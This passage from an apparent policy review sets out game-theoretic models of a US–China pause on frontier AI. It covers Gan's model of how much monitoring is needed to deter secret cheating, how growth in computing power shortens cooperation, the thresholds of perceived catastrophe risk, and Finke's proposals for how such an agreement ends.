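| What the country does | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries advance and end up with 1.0.

A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if nobody finds out in time and 1.0 if its rival discovers the breach and resumes development. Complying gets it 2.5, so cheating has no higher expected value if the chance of timely discovery is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. In the model, discoveries happen at random at a rate of m per month, so the chance of at least one within the w months the rival has to respond is 1 − e^(−mw). Deterrence therefore requires m to be at least 0.383/w, which is about 0.032 discoveries per month if the rival has 12 months and 0.064 if it has six.

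The other limit is what the countries will accept. Each gains 1.5 from a pause compared with a race, and monitoring reduces that gain by 27m. They will refuse any agreement that requires m to be above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Together, the two limits mean that the agreement works only if the time to respond is at least 6.9 months.

That time shrinks during the pause. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months, even though they have stopped using it to improve AI. A secret project that starts late in the pause has far more computing power than one that starts early, so the country behind needs less time to close the same gap with its paused rival's AI.

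| Month of the pause | Months available to respond | Discoveries per month needed | Payoff from complying, after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The countries would stop cooperating after month 18.9. By month 24, they could still deter cheating, but monitoring would leave each with a payoff of 0.70, less than the 1.0 from racing.

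Several changes would move that date:

| Change to the example | Cooperation can last until month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Resuming development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The country behind has as much computing power as the leader | Never starts |

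The model stops applying after month 31.8, because the leader's scheduled return to development then comes before its rival could catch up. The figure doesn't mean that cooperation breaks down at that point.

Matched safety research rewards compliance. In the example, it lowers the risk of catastrophe under a pause from 10 to 6.8 per cent, which raises each country's payoff to 2.6. If the agreement collapses, the lagging country goes back to its own weaker safety programme and loses this benefit.

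Slowing the growth of computing power would help more directly. The draft treaty's cap on chip production could do this, though Scher and colleagues proposed it mainly to stop countries from stockpiling chips. If computing power stopped growing, the time to respond would no longer shrink.

### What Gan's dates depend on

The dates are illustrative because Gan chose most of the numbers behind them, including the payoffs, the cost of monitoring, the probabilities of catastrophe and the 12 months the trailing country has to respond if the leader cheats. The six-month gap and the initial 12 months of catching up come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and strategic control. If the leader's secret progress also speeds up as computing power grows, cooperation may end at month 12.4 instead of 18.9. The general finding that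 more computing power leaves less time to respond is much more reliable than any of the dates.

A greater risk of catastrophe makes an agreement more valuable but makes the threat that supports it less credible. Gan's example puts the risk of catastrophe in a race at 40 per cent, but one variant uses the 80 per cent implied by the AI Futures scenario. At that level, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breach, so its threat isn't credible and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. Safety research gradually makes a race safer, and the agreement becomes possible, but only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

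Even with the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating, a country that cheats anyway has a 68 per cent chance of succeeding. Cutting that to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would require monitoring that costs each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Governments that care only about their own payoffs wouldn't pay this, but people outside the two countries might want them to.

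Gan's model leaves out false alarms, which could be especially harmful here. A false alarm in the fine model costs one honest member some money, but in Gan's model it could restart the race, which in the main example would raise the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 40 per cent. The monitoring cost also leaves out the risk that each side learns the other's military secrets, which is one reason arms control agreements are rare.

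The model also assumes that overtaking a paused rival is valuable in itself. In Gan's simulation, even if the trailing country cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the leader is still first to reach AI that surpasses top human experts, at month 39.6. A trailing government that cared only about reaching that level first would therefore have no reason to cheat, but one that wanted to use a temporary lead would have a reason.

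### How much danger states have to see

Gan assumes that both countries prefer a joint pause to a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* examines when this would be true. In its model, each country either races or pauses long enough to remove the risk of losing control of the superintelligence. A country that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. The benefit of winning safely is 1, and C is the loss from an uncontrolled superintelligence.

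Suppose the two countries are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and even a small lead would greatly improve a country's chances of winning. The paper's formulas then give two thresholds for C. Below about 1.6, racing is the only stable outcome. Above about 8.9, each country pauses even if the other races. In between, a joint pause and a race are both stable, so each country wants to pause if it trusts the other to do the same. If countries think the danger falls in this middle range, inspections that build trust may matter more than punishment.

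Sharing the benefits of AI makes a pause easier. If a country that lost the race safely still received 30 per cent of the winner's benefit, the thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. This resembles Tan's proposal to reward the developer that comes second. When one country is well ahead, it may pause while its rival races to overtake it, so the country behind would need the strongest incentives.

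In practice, an agreement depends on how large governments believe C to be. The paper cites expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes as signs that concern is rising. These are weak evidence that a government would give up a lead, since founding an institute is a tiny sacrifice by comparison. In the model, a pause also removes the risk entirely and neither country can cheat in secret. Both assumptions make an agreement look easier than it would be.

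Scher and colleagues agree that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, suggests that the two countries could begin by jointly promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, while each starts tracking chips at home. They would then set up direct lines between officials and warn each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The early steps require little, so the two countries should be more willing to take them than to comply with a halt. These steps would also let them practise verification before much depended on it. But chips and better algorithms would keep spreading in the meantime.

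### How the agreement ends

Countries are more likely to join an agreement if they know how they can leave. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines eight earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and finds that none set out criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mostly cover members that want to leave early.

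Finke recommends a five-year limit on AI training, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw because of extraordinary events after four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken. The withdrawal clause would let members respond if an outsider suddenly began to catch up, and Finke would leave it out if no outsider could.

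The draft treaty is much harder to leave. It has no end date and requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its large chip clusters. A country gains little by leaving, but one that fears being trapped may not join. Finke's shorter notice period makes joining less risky but weakens compliance. Even so, a country that announces its withdrawal warns the others, unlike one that cheats in secret.

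The two proposals also give reluctant members different powers. The draft treaty continues unless both the United States and China agree to relax it, so either can keep the halt in place after the danger has passed. Under Finke's plan, a member that wants to resume development could reject both the new conditions and an extension. Finke suggests that only some members might need to consent, which would reduce this risk but could make the others less willing to sign.

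It is difficult to decide when AI has become safe enough to end a halt. A fixed date is easy to verify but doesn't measure the remaining risk, and developers could spend the last months preparing to race. An absence of AI accidents is also fairly easy to check, but someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause one, and a good record with limited systems doesn't show that stronger ones would be safe. Progress in safety research is the most accurate guide, according to Finke, but experts may disagree about whether it is sufficient. Companies that stand to gain from ending the halt would also have a strong incentive to satisfy the wording of a test without reducing the danger.

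In Gan's main example, cooperation lasts 18.9 months, more than three years short of a five-year pause. Planning a longer pause doesn't by itself extend cooperation. In a variant with slower AI progress, Gan doubled the planned pause to 72 months, and cooperation ended at the same time. To make a five-year agreement last, the members would need to limit the growth of computing power, find cheaper ways to monitor each other, or increase what each gains from complying.
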